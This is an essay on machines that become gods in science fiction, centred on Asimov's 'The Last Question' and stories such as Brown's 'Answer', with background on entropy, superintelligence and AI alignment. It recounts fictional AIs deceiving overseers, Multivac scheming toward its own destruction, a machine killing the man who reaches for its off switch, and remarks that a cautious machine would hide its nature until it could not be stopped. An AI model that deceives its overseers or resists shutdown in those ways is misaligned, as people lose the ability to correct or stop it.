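# Artificial Intelligence as God in Fiction: "The Last Question" and the Stories That Followed

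## What it means for a machine to become a god

In science fiction, a machine that becomes a god usually starts as a tool. People build it to answer questions or guard a border, and it grows until it knows, controls or creates as much as the gods of religion do. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's short story "The Last Question" (1956), in which ever larger computers work for trillions of years on a question about the end of the universe. Writers have since returned to the idea in novels, films, television series and fan fiction, but their machines have little in common except this growth. Some rule by terror, others look after people much as a good owner looks after a pet, and a few bring back the dead.

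Critics have no settled name for a machine that becomes a god. The term "emergent machine deity" adapts the title of the closest thing to one, David Hipple's *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (2020), an article on artificial intelligence in science fiction. The term means a fictional machine that people build or set in motion and that grows until it has the powers usually given to a god. Hipple is mainly interested in the people who meet such machines and in how readily they feel the numinous, the theologian Rudolf Otto's word for an experience of the holy that mixes dread with attraction.

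An emergent property belongs to a whole but to none of its parts, as a traffic jam belongs to no single car. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction applies the term to minds that arise in data-processing systems once these are complex enough. Its classic example is Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), in which engineers link all the computers in the universe. Becoming conscious does not by itself make a machine a god. Mike, the lunar computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), becomes conscious after its operators repeatedly expand it, and then joins a revolution as one of several conspirators.

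### Rebels, idols and instruments

The robot rebel is the most familiar of three figures that resemble the emergent machine deity but differ from it. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and kill almost all of humanity. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an atom-powered metal brain builds an army of robots 300 feet tall. These machines win or nearly win a war, but victory gives them no more control over the universe than their makers had, and a better army could have stopped them. A machine deity need not rebel, and Asimov's never does.

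People worship an idol, but it has no mind. The flying stone head in the film *Zardoz* (1974) is a clear example. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is a harder case. Its characters live in underground cells where a worldwide Machine feeds, entertains and connects them, and they eventually pray to it. Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, describes it as a central machine that makes all the decisions. *Deus ex Machina*, a University of Chicago Divinity School essay on religion and science fiction, gives a reading that fits the plot better. In that reading, the Machine has no consciousness and is managed by a Central Committee, which introduces official reverence only because the citizens demand it. The Machine has enormous effects on people but no will of its own. Without believers, nothing about it would be godlike, whereas the computer in "Answer" would be just as dangerous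 without them.

The last of the three is the computer that serves a god who already exists. In Arthur C. Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God" (1953), monks hire a computer to list every name of God because they believe God made mankind for this purpose. The computer finishes the list quickly, but the work doesn't change it, and it is still rented equipment at the end of the story.

### Six attributes

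What counts as a god's power differs between religions, but six attributes cover most of what writers have given to machines.

| Attribute | In the gods of religion | In a machine deity |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Awareness of every event and thought, often of the future too | All human records, constant observation, predictions that people cannot upset |
| Power | The ability to do anything, miracles included | Command of weapons, factories or matter itself |
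| Presence everywhere | Being in all places at once | Terminals, networks or hardware throughout space |
| Judgment | Final moral authority, with reward and punishment | Decisions on who lives and by what rules, without appeal |
| Salvation | Rescue from death, suffering or the end of the world | Cures, resurrection, or uploads, which are people's minds inside a computer |
| Creation | The making of the universe | Simulated worlds, or a new physical universe |

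Five of the six have counterparts in *ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024), which compares the attributes of God with those of a future superintelligent AI. Uyar's list lacks salvation, which the stories need because the machine so often offers rescue. It does include benevolence and a personal relationship with believers, but these are better left out of a definition because the stories differ on whether the machine is kind.

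Uyar's main concern is belief. People don't check a cheap calculator's multiplication of two five-digit numbers, and Uyar expects them to extend the same trust to a far more capable machine, until they take its moral decisions as infallible too. In one scenario, an AI that has already ended a world war names a hundred people who must die tomorrow for the good of future generations, and Uyar asks whether anyone would still object. This worry about idolatry could come true even for a machine with quite modest powers. In a story about a machine deity, the situation is harsher because objecting may make no difference.

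Uyar argues that an AI could create only virtual worlds, because the conservation of mass would prevent it from making physical things. But physicists routinely turn energy into new particles, so a machine with enough energy could make matter. A machine trying to make or renew a universe would run into a different law, the second law of thermodynamics.

### Entropy and heat death

Entropy measures how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. For example, the temperature difference between a cup of coffee at 80°C and a room at 20°C could drive a small engine. A few hours later, the coffee and the room are the same temperature. All the energy is still in the room, but no engine can use it, because heat does work only when it flows from something hot to something cooler.

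Physicists measure this with entropy. When heat Q enters or leaves a body at absolute temperature T, the body's entropy rises or falls by Q/T. Suppose 1,000 joules pass from the coffee, at 353 kelvin, to the room, at 293 kelvin. The coffee loses about 2.8 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room gains about 3.4, so the total rises by roughly 0.6. If the same heat flowed back unaided, the total would fall by 0.6. The second law of thermodynamics rules that out, because entropy does not fall in a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. The reason is statistical. Energy can be spread among the molecules of a room in vastly more ways than it can be held in one cup, so random motion practically never gathers it up again.

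A refrigerator can take heat out of cold food without breaking this rule because it draws electricity from outside and warms the kitchen, which raises entropy there by more than the food loses. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy. Stars will use up their fuel and their light will thin out until no usable energy remains anywhere, a state called heat death. The smallest stars can burn for trillions of years, but thinking uses energy, so a mind that lives long enough will eventually have none left. However intelligent a machine is, it will therefore die unless it can reverse entropy. A machine that can do so could also start a universe again.

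### Superintelligence, singularity, control and alignment

Superintelligence, a term from the study of artificial intelligence, means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public petition against a rush to build one, similarly describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Intelligence alone does not make a machine a god, since a superintelligence in a sealed room would know a great deal but have no power.

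In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) doubted that a superhuman machine could be kept confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and Vinge thought the prisoner would sooner or later offer "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

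Vinge used the word "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible for people to foresee. He built on a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, a machine that beats people at all intellectual activities can also design a better machine than people can. That machine can design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" follows. Good added the condition that the first such machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge thought this naive, because such a machine would no more be mankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030, through computers that "wake up", networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

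Vinge closed with a remark by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who gave the name God to any mind that has grown "beyond the scale of our comprehension". This is an odd test, because a mind that nobody could understand would pass it even if all it did was run a lighthouse. Such a mind would not be an emergent machine deity, which has to be able to do what gods do.

Loss of control is the state in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule a machine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, this would require an AI to have abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the chance. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and some think it implausible. The report also distinguishes an active form, in which the system works against oversight, from a passive one, in which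 people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Both forms appear in fiction. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), an example of the passive form, people depend so heavily on the benevolent Machine that it leaves Earth to save them from stagnation.

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers or humanity want. It can fail because the makers set a goal that only approximates their wishes. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. Alignment can also fail because the AI learns the wrong goal from its training. When researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot and then moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. Storytellers prefer the purest form of the first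 failure, the literal goal, in which a machine carries out an instruction exactly as worded, with results its author did not want.

Alignment and control are separate matters, and keeping them apart makes the stories easier to follow. A machine can give people everything they want and still be impossible to stop, while one with dreadful aims does little harm if someone can shut it down.

### Why the 1950s

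Much of the motif is older than the electronic computer. People pray to a machine in Forster's 1909 story. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), a human mind crosses the cosmos to its creator, who makes one universe after another but was not built by anyone. Judging by Franklin's summary, a 1930 play by Lionel Britton is closer to the motif, with a gigantic mechanical brain that ends as the only intelligence on a doomed Earth fifty million years from now.

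Computers of the 1950s gave writers a model for a godlike machine. The first Univac, a room-filling computer, went to the United States Census Bureau in 1951, and on election night in 1952 the CBS television network used another to forecast the result from early returns. Franklin argues that because real computers were so large, writers imagined colossal ones and sometimes concentrated a whole society's computing in a single central mind. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) had already described a screen and keyboard in every home, connected to a shared network. But a household appliance is hard to see as a god, and the large central machine became the lasting image.

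Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, added a theory of purpose. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. Under this theory, machines as well as living things can have goals. A thermostat is a simple example, because it measures the effect of its own action and adjusts. Brown soon took up the fashionable word, calling the computer in "Answer" a "cybernetics machine".

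Turing (1950) had by then explained, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, that a single digital computer with enough storage and speed and the right program can imitate any other, so nobody need design a new kind of machine for each new task. He also noted that one can imagine adding storage without limit. A storyteller can therefore have the computer that does the accounts in the first scene run the galaxy in the last, changing only its size.

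Turing also answered the religious objection that God gives souls only to humans. He replied that this view limited God's omnipotence, and that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do. The builders would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". He was not much impressed by theological arguments on either side, and suspected that they appealed to people who feared that Man would lose his "commanding position". He offered consolation for that fear, half in jest, rather than a rebuttal. In a talk the following year, he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

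### Which stories to examine

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry puts Brown's and Asimov's machines among those that become "literally Godlike", along with Frank Herbert's in *Destination: Void* (1966). It separately lists huge computers that have delusions of grandeur and the power to back them up, such as the one in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966). The distinction is reasonable in theory but hard to keep in practice, because Colossus can destroy cities at will whether or not it is deluded.

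The stories that follow therefore come from both groups. In each, people built the machine or started the process that led to it, and the machine actually has at least three of the six attributes. Each also gives enough detail to show how the machine gained its power, what bound it, whether anyone could have stopped it and what became of the people. In Vinge's and Iain M. Banks's novels, most of the growth is in the past, and the books are about living with the result. Of the many works that qualify, the selection favors those that later writers and AI researchers keep coming back to, along with some recent ones in which uploads and alignment have changed the plot. It therefore leans towards famous works in English. It can show how widely the endings vary, but not how common each one is.

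## Asimov's "The Last Question"

"The Last Question" first appeared in the November 1956 issue of *Science Fiction Quarterly*. It is about nine pages long but covers ten trillion years. Six times in that span, someone asks a computer how to reverse the running-down of the universe, and each time it replies that it lacks the data. By the time it works out the answer, nobody is left to hear it, so it demonstrates the answer by making a universe.

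Multivac, the first computer in the story, had already appeared in Asimov's fiction. He coined the name in imitation of Univac, mistakenly believing that "Univac" meant a machine with a single vacuum tube. In "Franchise" (1955), Multivac picks one American as the most representative, and that person's answers to its questions decide every elected office in the country. The plot is an extreme extension of Univac's forecast of the 1952 election. Visit Rochester's *RMSC kicks off Strasenburgh Planetarium's 50th anniversary August 1* (2018), a museum announcement, traces "The Last Question" to the same forecast.

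### From Multivac to AC

"The Last Question" opens on May 21, 2061, a week after Multivac has made it possible to run the whole Earth on sunlight from one orbiting station. Two of the computer's attendants, Alexander Adell and Bertram Lupov, escape the celebrations and share a bottle in the underground chambers that house part of the machine. Adell says that people now have all the energy they could use, forever. Lupov objects that the Sun will last perhaps ten billion years, and that moving to another star afterwards won't help because all the stars are running down together. They bet five dollars on whether the decline could ever be reversed. Adell, just drunk enough to try, asks Multivac whether mankind will one day be able to make the dead Sun young again without a net expenditure of energy. The machine goes dark and quiet, then its teletype prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER."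 By the next morning both men have forgotten the incident.

Each later scene follows the same pattern with different people and a different machine. From the third scene on, the computers work partly or wholly through hyperspace, a realm outside ordinary space that ships and signals use as a shortcut.

| Scene | The computer | Who understands it | How people reach it | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
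| The bet, 2061 | Multivac, with miles of panels | Attendants with a vague idea of its general plan | Coded symbols in, teletype out | Insufficient data |
| A family on a spaceship | A Microvac, a metal rod as long as the ship | Not the owner, who knows almost nothing about it | Speech in, printed strip out | The same five words |
| Two officials, about 20,000 years after the bet | The Galactic AC, a thousand feet across, on its own small world | Nobody whom Asimov mentions | A two-inch cube that speaks | Insufficient data |
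| Zee Prime, a wandering mind | The Universal AC, a two-foot globe with the rest in hyperspace | Nobody, since each machine designs the next | Thought, from anywhere | Insufficient data "as yet" |
| Man, all human minds in one | The Cosmic AC, entirely in hyperspace | Nobody, since Man can't grasp its size or nature | Man simply asks, because it is all around | Insufficient data "as yet", and a promise to keep working |
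| The last fusion, after ten trillion years | AC | Nobody | The last mind asks and then merges with it | Insufficient data "as yet" |
| The machine alone | AC | Nobody | No one is left to ask | "Let there be light!" |

The visible part of the computer shrinks as its reach grows, until no part of it is in space. People also need less and less effort to use it. Naomi Cooperman points out in *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, an essay in a student journal, that only Adell has to translate his question into symbols. Later people speak to the computer, and then just think at it. The early computers report only that they lack data, but from the Universal AC onward the replies add "as yet", which implies that an answer may come.

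The questions grow more urgent as the end gets closer. Adell asks because of a bet, and the officials ask half seriously while drafting a report. Zee Prime, whose mind roams between galaxies while his body lies on a planet, asks after learning that humanity's original Sun is dead. The computer's reply upsets him so much that he starts gathering hydrogen to build a small star. By the fifth scene almost every star is a fading white dwarf, and Man asks about its own death.

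### How control passes to the machine

No one in the story fights the computer for control or seems to notice giving it up. In 2061 two of Multivac's attendants, Adell and Lupov, know it as well as anyone alive, but it adjusts and corrects itself because people could not do so quickly or well enough. The attendants feed it data, reword questions to suit it and translate its answers. Asimov calls them "faithful", a word that can also describe religious believers.

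Jerrodd, the father on the spaceship, is proud to have his own Microvac, which his family needs to reach its new planet. He knows very little about it except that it answers questions and steers the ship. He has nearly forgotten that the "ac" in its name once stood for "automatic computer" ("analog computer" in the 1956 magazine text).

The officials are still alive because the Galactic AC found out how to prevent old age. One of them, MQ-17J, complains that this has undone all its other solutions, because people who never die soon run out of room. This is the only complaint about the computer in the story. When his colleague VJ-23X says that MQ-17J surely wouldn't want to give up living, he snaps "Not at all", then softens it to "Not yet".

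By Zee Prime's time, people no longer help build the computer. Each Universal AC spends a million years or more gathering the data to build a better one, and its knowledge and individuality pass into the successor. Asimov published the story nine years before I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion, but the process in the story is far slower. The computers lack data about how the universe runs down, and that data takes trillions of years to become available.

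In the last step, the minds that make up Man merge with AC one by one, and each body loses its separate identity in a way that Asimov calls "somehow not a loss but a gain". He doesn't explain how it is a gain, and nobody comes back to confirm it. A few lines later he writes that there was "now no man" to receive the answer, which sounds more like a loss.

People could probably have stopped Multivac in 2061, when it sat in a known place with technicians around it and Earth had burned coal and uranium until the week before. Switching off the Microvac would have left Jerrodd adrift between the stars. By Zee Prime's time, an attacker would hardly have known where to look for the Universal AC, since Zee Prime knows of only one man who ever came close enough to sense it. But nobody in the story wants to stop the computer. At each stage people passively lose control by giving up a task that the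 computer does better, in return for something they badly want.

The computer gains this trust without deceiving anyone. The only comforting lie in the story comes from a father, Jerrodd. When he explains that the stars will run down like a toy robot, his two daughters cry and beg him to ask the Microvac how to turn the stars on again. He asks, but tells it to print the answer so that the girls won't hear it. The strip carries the same five words that Adell received. Jerrodd cheerfully announces that the Microvac "will take care of everything when the time comes", then destroys the strip. His lie turns out to be true trillions of years later. The computers could easily have soothed people in the same way, but each one admits that it doesn't know the answer.

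### The officials' arithmetic

The two officials are writing to the Galactic Council about crowding. The population doubles every ten years and will fill the Galaxy within five years, but about a hundred billion other galaxies are available. MQ-17J estimates that people will fill a thousand galaxies in a hundred years, a million in a thousand years, and the entire known universe in ten thousand.

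Only his first figure is right. If people start with one full galaxy and double every ten years, they fill 2^10, or 1,024, galaxies after a hundred years. Ten more doublings multiply that by 1,024 again, so they reach a million galaxies after 200 years, not 1,000. A thousand years is 100 doublings, enough to fill more than a million trillion trillion galaxies. The hundred billion available galaxies would be full in about 370 years, since 37 doublings give roughly 137 billion.

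MQ-17J's first two figures grow with the cube of time, like the volume of a sphere expanding at a steady speed. That would suit a civilization limited by the speed of its ships, but his people cross hyperspace instantly. He wants to alarm the Council, yet the true deadline is about 27 times closer than he thinks. The error is probably Asimov's, since neither official notices it. They also don't ask the Galactic AC to check the calculation, though MQ-17J has a link to it in his pocket.

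MQ-17J also warns that energy will run out before the galaxies do. People use two "sunpower units" a year, and the Galaxy puts out a thousand. If energy use grew only as fast as the population, it would reach the Galaxy's whole output after nine doublings, in about 90 years. But by then people would be living in some 360 galaxies and using only about 0.3 percent of their combined output. Energy would run out first only if energy use per person also grew. MQ-17J does say that demand is growing faster than the population, but for his warning to come true, use per person would have to double at least every 43 years or so.

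Neither shortage has much to do with entropy. A star burns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses its light, so saving energy would not make the stars last longer. VJ-23X suggests building new stars from interstellar gas, and MQ-17J asks sarcastically whether they could also use dissipated heat. His joke comes closer to the real problem than his figures do, because heat that has spread evenly through space, unlike unburned gas, is no longer a source of usable energy. MQ-17J then asks the Galactic AC whether entropy can ever be reversed.

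### Servant or god

AC behaves as a servant to the end. It punishes no one and never asks for worship. When Man tells the Cosmic AC to collect more data, it agrees, and adds that it has been doing so for a hundred billion years. Asked whether it will keep working on the problem, it replies "I will". AC keeps this promise after the last human mind has gone. Asimov writes that it then exists only for the sake of the last question, and cannot "release his consciousness" until it has found the answer.

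AC has the powers of a god. It has answered every question but one, and it is present everywhere. It has saved people from old age, and a new world was built for the bodies of the people who lived around the original Sun before that star died, though Zee Prime learns this only when he asks whether they were killed. Finally, it creates a universe. Of the six attributes that writers give to machine gods, AC lacks only judgment, because it never decides what anyone deserves. Jerrodd's daughter calls the Microvac "him", and Zee Prime does the same with the Universal AC, but the narrator uses "it" until Man has merged with the machine, and then "his".

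AC's last act is the hardest to classify. AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an "oracle". AC is a good oracle for trillions of years, and then it acts without an order. People had asked how to reverse entropy, or whether it was possible, but none of them told the computer to do it. Still, Adell's question was about making the Sun young again, and the last mind asks whether the chaos can be turned into the universe "once more", so both clearly wanted it done. AC acts on that wish and so avoids the mistake of pursuing a goal too literally.

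AC gains a god's power but keeps serving people long after they have lost all control over it. Asimov doesn't explain why. Nobody gives the computer anything like the Three Laws that protect people from the robots in his other stories, and its purpose has to survive every handover from one machine to the next. If each machine lasted a million years, a hundred billion years would take 100,000 handovers. If each handover had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the original purpose, the chance of it surviving them all would be 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The happy ending depends on near-perfect copying, which Asimov takes for granted.

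He also gives the computer something close to a creed. When Man asks whether the problem might be insoluble, the Cosmic AC replies that no problem is insoluble "in all conceivable circumstances". It offers no evidence, and the claim is false in mathematics, since no one could find the largest prime number under any circumstances. The computer is cautious in everything it says about entropy, but it has faith that an answer exists.

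Cooperman gives a darker account of the machine. She uses the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser's idea of ideology, the imaginary form in which people picture their real conditions of life. In her reading, Multivac stands for ideology, and people sink deeper into it as their bodies matter less. Her best evidence is that the characters' names change from Jerrodd to VJ-23X, which sounds like a part number, and by then nobody finds this odd. She also counts Zee Prime and Dee Sub Wun as mechanical names, but they are how a mathematician would read Z′ and D₁ aloud. Her claim that Multivac's use of resources leads to the destruction of all material life is less convincing, because the stars would have burned out without it and the computer helps people last much longer.

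Cooperman doesn't think that ideology explains the ending. If it did, she argues, the computer would finish in complete control of humanity. Instead, it is in humanity's debt, because people gave it the question that leads it to create. She draws on the critic Roland Barthes, who held that readers remake a text each time they interpret it. By repeatedly questioning the world, people keep the computer looking for a new version of it. This fits the plot better than the first reading, but it makes the ending sound more like a joint achievement than it is, because the last stretch of thinking, which Asimov describes as "timeless", takes place with nobody there to ask anything.

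### "Let there be light"

The final lines closely follow the opening of Genesis, in which the earth is without form, darkness covers the deep, and the spirit of God moves over the waters before God says "Let there be light". Asimov's AC "brooded over what was now Chaos", and some translators render the Hebrew verb for the spirit's movement as "brooded". AC then gives the same command, and light appears. The story ends on a dash, as if readers already knew the rest.

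Asimov doesn't settle whether this light belongs to a new universe or to ours. Some details point to a new one. Matter, energy, space and time have all ended, and AC thinks about "how best" to act before it organizes a program, which suggests that it could choose among possible designs and didn't have to repeat the old universe.

The main reason to think that the computer creates our own universe is its command, "Let there be light". Readers know these words from Genesis as an account of how their own world began, and if the computer were creating a different universe, the words would only echo that account. Lupov also hints at this reading in the first scene when he says that everything began in an original cosmic explosion, "whatever that was", which the ending then explains. In a headnote to a later printing, Asimov wrote that he had set himself two tasks. One was to tell several trillion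 years of human history in a short story, and he would not name the other for fear of spoiling the story. He may well have meant the creation of the world.

Cooperman sees in the ending a "continual loop of existence". Such a loop could take two forms. In one, every universe produces people who build a computer that makes the next universe, so our own universe was made by a computer that began as an earlier people's Multivac. This leaves open where the first universe came from, or whether there was one. In the other, there is only one universe, and its history is a circle. AC creates the same people who will one day build AC, the bet is one of its own causes, and neither humanity nor the machine came first.

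The repeating version fits the text better because it gives AC a real choice of program and explains why the command is the one in Genesis. In a closed circle, AC could only make the universe that had made it. Both versions contradict ordinary belief by making the God of Genesis a machine with human builders.

Asimov also leaves open whether the dead return. All human minds are inside AC when it speaks, yet there is "now no man" to hear. The new light might shine on the same people, on their successors or on no one for billions of years. Asimov doesn't explain how AC reverses entropy either. AC exists outside the universe, so in principle it could lower the universe's entropy from there, as an outside power supply lets a refrigerator cool food.

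### Asimov's favorite story

The story was Asimov's own favorite, partly because of how easily he wrote it. Open Culture's *Isaac Asimov’s Favorite Story “The Last Question” Read by Leonard Nimoy* (2015) quotes him as saying that the idea came all at once and that he wrote it "in white-heat", hardly changing a word. He also enjoyed its effect on readers, who often wrote to ask for the title of a story that they thought might be his. It was always this one. Asimov noted that they forgot the title, and sometimes the author, but never the ending. He included the story in his collection *Nine Tomorrows* (1959), and publishers have reprinted it many times since.

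Much of the story's fame came from planetariums, where audiences could watch the stars go out overhead. Visit Rochester describes a show that the Strasenburgh Planetarium in Rochester, New York, produced in 1972 with the Abrams Planetarium in Michigan. It went on to 45 other planetariums in 23 American states, as well as Canada, Northern Ireland and Hong Kong. Asimov saw a preview in Rochester and later wrote that it finally convinced him that the story was the best he had ever done. He added, as a "private conviction", that it was the best science-fiction story by anyone.

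Accounts disagree about when the actor Leonard Nimoy narrated the show. According to Open Culture, he read the story at the Abrams Planetarium in 1966, but Visit Rochester says the producers added his narration in 1981. The later date is more likely because it comes from the museum that made the show, and because in 1966 Nimoy had only just become known through the first season of *Star Trek*. In *Letter from Isaac Asimov granting permission* (May 10, 1972), held by the Denver Museum of Nature and Science, Asimov licenses the planetarium version for a royalty, which fits a production from about that year. He updated the script in 1989 to include quasars and black holes.

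During the 1972 visit to Rochester, Asimov also said in a lecture that people should not fear the powerful computers of the future. Mankind's moral record was so bad, he said, that he couldn't "imagine a machine being worse". The remark helps explain why he felt no need to give AC a safeguard.

Later readers have mostly agreed with Asimov about the story's quality. Asimov Reviews, a website that covers his work, calls it his best short fiction "hands down". The University of Liverpool chose it for *The Great Read* (2021), alongside stories by George Orwell, Toni Morrison and Elizabeth Bowen. Dinah Birch's introduction to the anthology places the story in the context of 1950s computing, when engineers were starting to think about centralizing resources across countries. That background has dated, as have the story's paper slips and teletype. Critics also pair the story with Fredric Brown's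 "Answer", published two years earlier, which treats the same idea as a threat.

### The Multivac that wants to die

Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (1958) describes a less contented Multivac, which fills Washington, D.C., out to the suburbs and extends into every town on Earth. It runs the economy and holds a complete file on each of four billion people, who confess their most secret thoughts to it when they turn eighteen. Every morning it predicts the day's crimes in a report six inches thick that no human could read, and it has nearly abolished murder.

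Multivac predicts a crime that its staff are afraid to report to their chairman. The suspect is Joseph Manners of Baltimore, who insists he is planning nothing. The staff put him under observation, then house arrest, and finally in custody, but the probability of the crime rises from 12.3 to 17.3 and then to 22.4 percent. They have the wrong person, because Multivac keeps the data of Manners's sixteen-year-old son, Ben, in his father's file. Ben asks Multivac how to help his father, and it sends him to Washington with precise directions through its own security. Guards catch him just before he pulls a lever that would have burned out enough circuits to require a month of repairs.

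Multivac had planned all of this. It accused the father so that the son would come to ask for help, and it chose this family because the guards would take Ben for a messenger and let him through. The plan failed only because Multivac had to obey instructions to record its answers and to report the danger to itself truthfully. Ali Othman, the official who works this out, says that with practice it "will probably learn deceit" and will eventually succeed. He then asks Multivac what it wants more than anything else, a question no one has put to it before. It answers, "I want to die." Asimov took the line from the ancient story of the Sibyl of Cumae, a prophetess who gives the same reply to the boys who question her.

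This Multivac has much less power than AC, but its overseers are in a worse position. They can stay in control only while the machine tells them the truth about itself, and they have just learned that it has reason to stop doing so. They also can't grant its wish, because the government and the economy would collapse without it. "The Last Question" seems less cheerful after this story. In ten trillion years nobody asks AC what it wants, and the phrase about not being free to "release his consciousness" could describe a prisoner as easily as a faithful servant.

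Asimov (1975) supplied the missing attribute, judgment, in *The Life and Times of Multivac*, a story for the New York Times set after a catastrophe that has left only five million people alive. Multivac keeps them comfortable, judges their trials and can forbid any way of life that it thinks will reduce human happiness. A small group of rebels considers this slavery, and one of them complains that people now live "worthlessly". Ronald Bakst, a designer of mathematical games, betrays a fellow rebel to win the computer's trust, then gives it a problem in breeding a more contented humanity. The problem distracts Multivac so much that he can walk up to a vital joint and pull it apart.

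In this story, unlike "The Last Question", someone stops the machine, and he can do it only because it wants people to be happy. In the magazine Creative Computing's 1976 reprint, Bakst tells the other rebels they are free. They stare at him in silence, and he asks uncertainly, "Isn't that what you want?"

"The Last Answer" (Asimov, 1980), first published in *Analog* in January 1980, has a god that is not a machine. Murray Templeton, an atheist physicist, dies of a heart attack and finds himself alone with a Voice. When he asks whether it is God, the Voice is amused and replies that no answer would make sense to him and that it can usefully say only "I am", which is also how God answers Moses in Exodus. The Voice made the universe to produce intelligent minds, and after death it collects the ones it wants. Their task is to think for all eternity and amuse it with new ideas.

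In "The Last Answer," the Voice is a god that makes people so that they will think for it, whereas in "The Last Question" people give their hardest problem to a machine, which thinks on their behalf until it becomes a god. The Voice is also a harsh master, and suicide is no escape, because the Voice can put a mind back together. Templeton then realizes that the Voice knows nothing of its own beginning and so may know nothing of how it could end, and he resolves to spend eternity finding a way to destroy it. The Voice is pleased, since this seems to be the one thing it wants to learn. The writer Paul Nahin, who counted "The Last Answer" among Asimov's best stories, objected that with infinite time the Voice should be able to think of anything that Templeton can.

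## Machines that rule by force: "Answer", Colossus and AM

Asimov's computers gain power slowly, and people hand it over because they like what they get in return. In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the machine instead takes control suddenly and against its builders' will. Brown never reveals what his machine wants, Jones's enforces peace, and Ellison's tortures the last five people on Earth. In all three, the trouble starts when separate computers become one.

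### The fused switch

Brown's "Answer" is only about 250 words long. An engineer named Dwar Ev solders the final connection with gold as trillions watch on television, then throws the switch that joins the computers of ninety-six billion planets. His colleague Dwar Reyn asks a question that no single computer has been able to answer: "Is there a God?" The machine replies without hesitation, "Yes, now there is a God." Ev, suddenly afraid, leaps for the switch. A bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

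The machine's reply is the story's famous line, but the switch matters more. Anyone can program a computer to call itself God, and people can still turn that computer off. Ev could have done so if he had reached the switch just after the reply. People lose control of the machine only when the lightning fuses the switch in the on position.

The lightning is also better evidence than the reply that the machine is a god. The engineers joined the computers to pool their knowledge and gave them no means of striking people dead. Brown doesn't explain where the bolt comes from, but readers understand it because lightning is the weapon of Zeus. The machine can use this power against the one safeguard that its builders planned.

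The engineers might have done better to go slowly. They could have connected all ninety-six billion planets in 37 steps by doubling the number each time, with a weaker machine and a working switch at every step but the last. This would have helped only if the smaller machines gave some sign of what was coming. If godhood appeared all at once at some size, the engineers would still have had no warning. The machine isn't very careful either, since it announces itself while the switch still works. A more cautious one would have answered no, or claimed insufficient data, and waited until the engineers left.

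The editor Jim Baen read "Answer" some years after "The Last Question", and his first thought was "It's the same story!" In an afterword to a reprint of Brown's story, he explains that he later decided the two stories happened to share a plot but were otherwise nothing alike.

| | "Answer" | "The Last Question" |
|---|---|---|
| Time the machine needs to become a god | An instant | Ten trillion years |
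| How it grows | People join existing computers | Each computer designs the next |
| What people ask | Whether there is a God | Whether entropy can be reversed |
| How it replies | At once | Insufficient data, six times, then an act |
| Who resists | One man, who dies | Nobody |
| Its miracle | Lightning that strikes a man down | Light that begins a universe |
| The people at the end | Trillions, alive and watching | None outside the machine |

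The two plots are most alike in their endings, where each machine answers its question by changing the facts. In "Answer", the true answer to Reyn's question may well be no until Ev throws the switch, and in "The Last Question", entropy only increases until AC reverses it.

"The Last Question" and "Answer" differ most over whether a machine so much stronger than people is dangerous in itself. Asimov's computer could destroy its makers at almost any time in trillions of years but never does. Brown's kills a man within a minute, though only because he tries to turn it off. It might be kind to everyone else, but the story ends before anyone can find out.

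### Half an hour to decide

Jones's and Ellison's machines begin as weapons, unlike Brown's, which belongs to no army. The armed forces also had a large part in the history of real computers. *Military Roots*, a chapter on the origins of the electronic computer, traces most of the money for the computer's postwar development to the American military. One of the biggest projects was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of radars and computers that watched for Soviet bombers. Together We Served's *Memories of the Largest Computer Ever Built*, a former officer's account, describes one of SAGE's 24 American sectors in the early 1960s. The system was semi-automatic because the computers combined the radar reports and worked out courses for fighter planes, but officers decided whether to attack.

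Long-range missiles made this division of labor harder to keep. They could reach their targets in about thirty minutes, while bombers took hours. A president would have to decide on retaliation very quickly, using evidence from machines that made mistakes. In October 1960 an American early-warning radar in Greenland mistook the rising Moon for a missile attack. A computer in charge of the missiles would never hesitate, panic or turn traitor, but it might have launched them in response to that false alarm.

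Andrews Henningfeld (2002) writes in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, a study guide to Ellison's story, that computers controlled the American nuclear arsenal in those years. This is overstated, because people still had to order and carry out a launch. But she is right about the anxiety, which she thinks nearly equaled the fear of communism.

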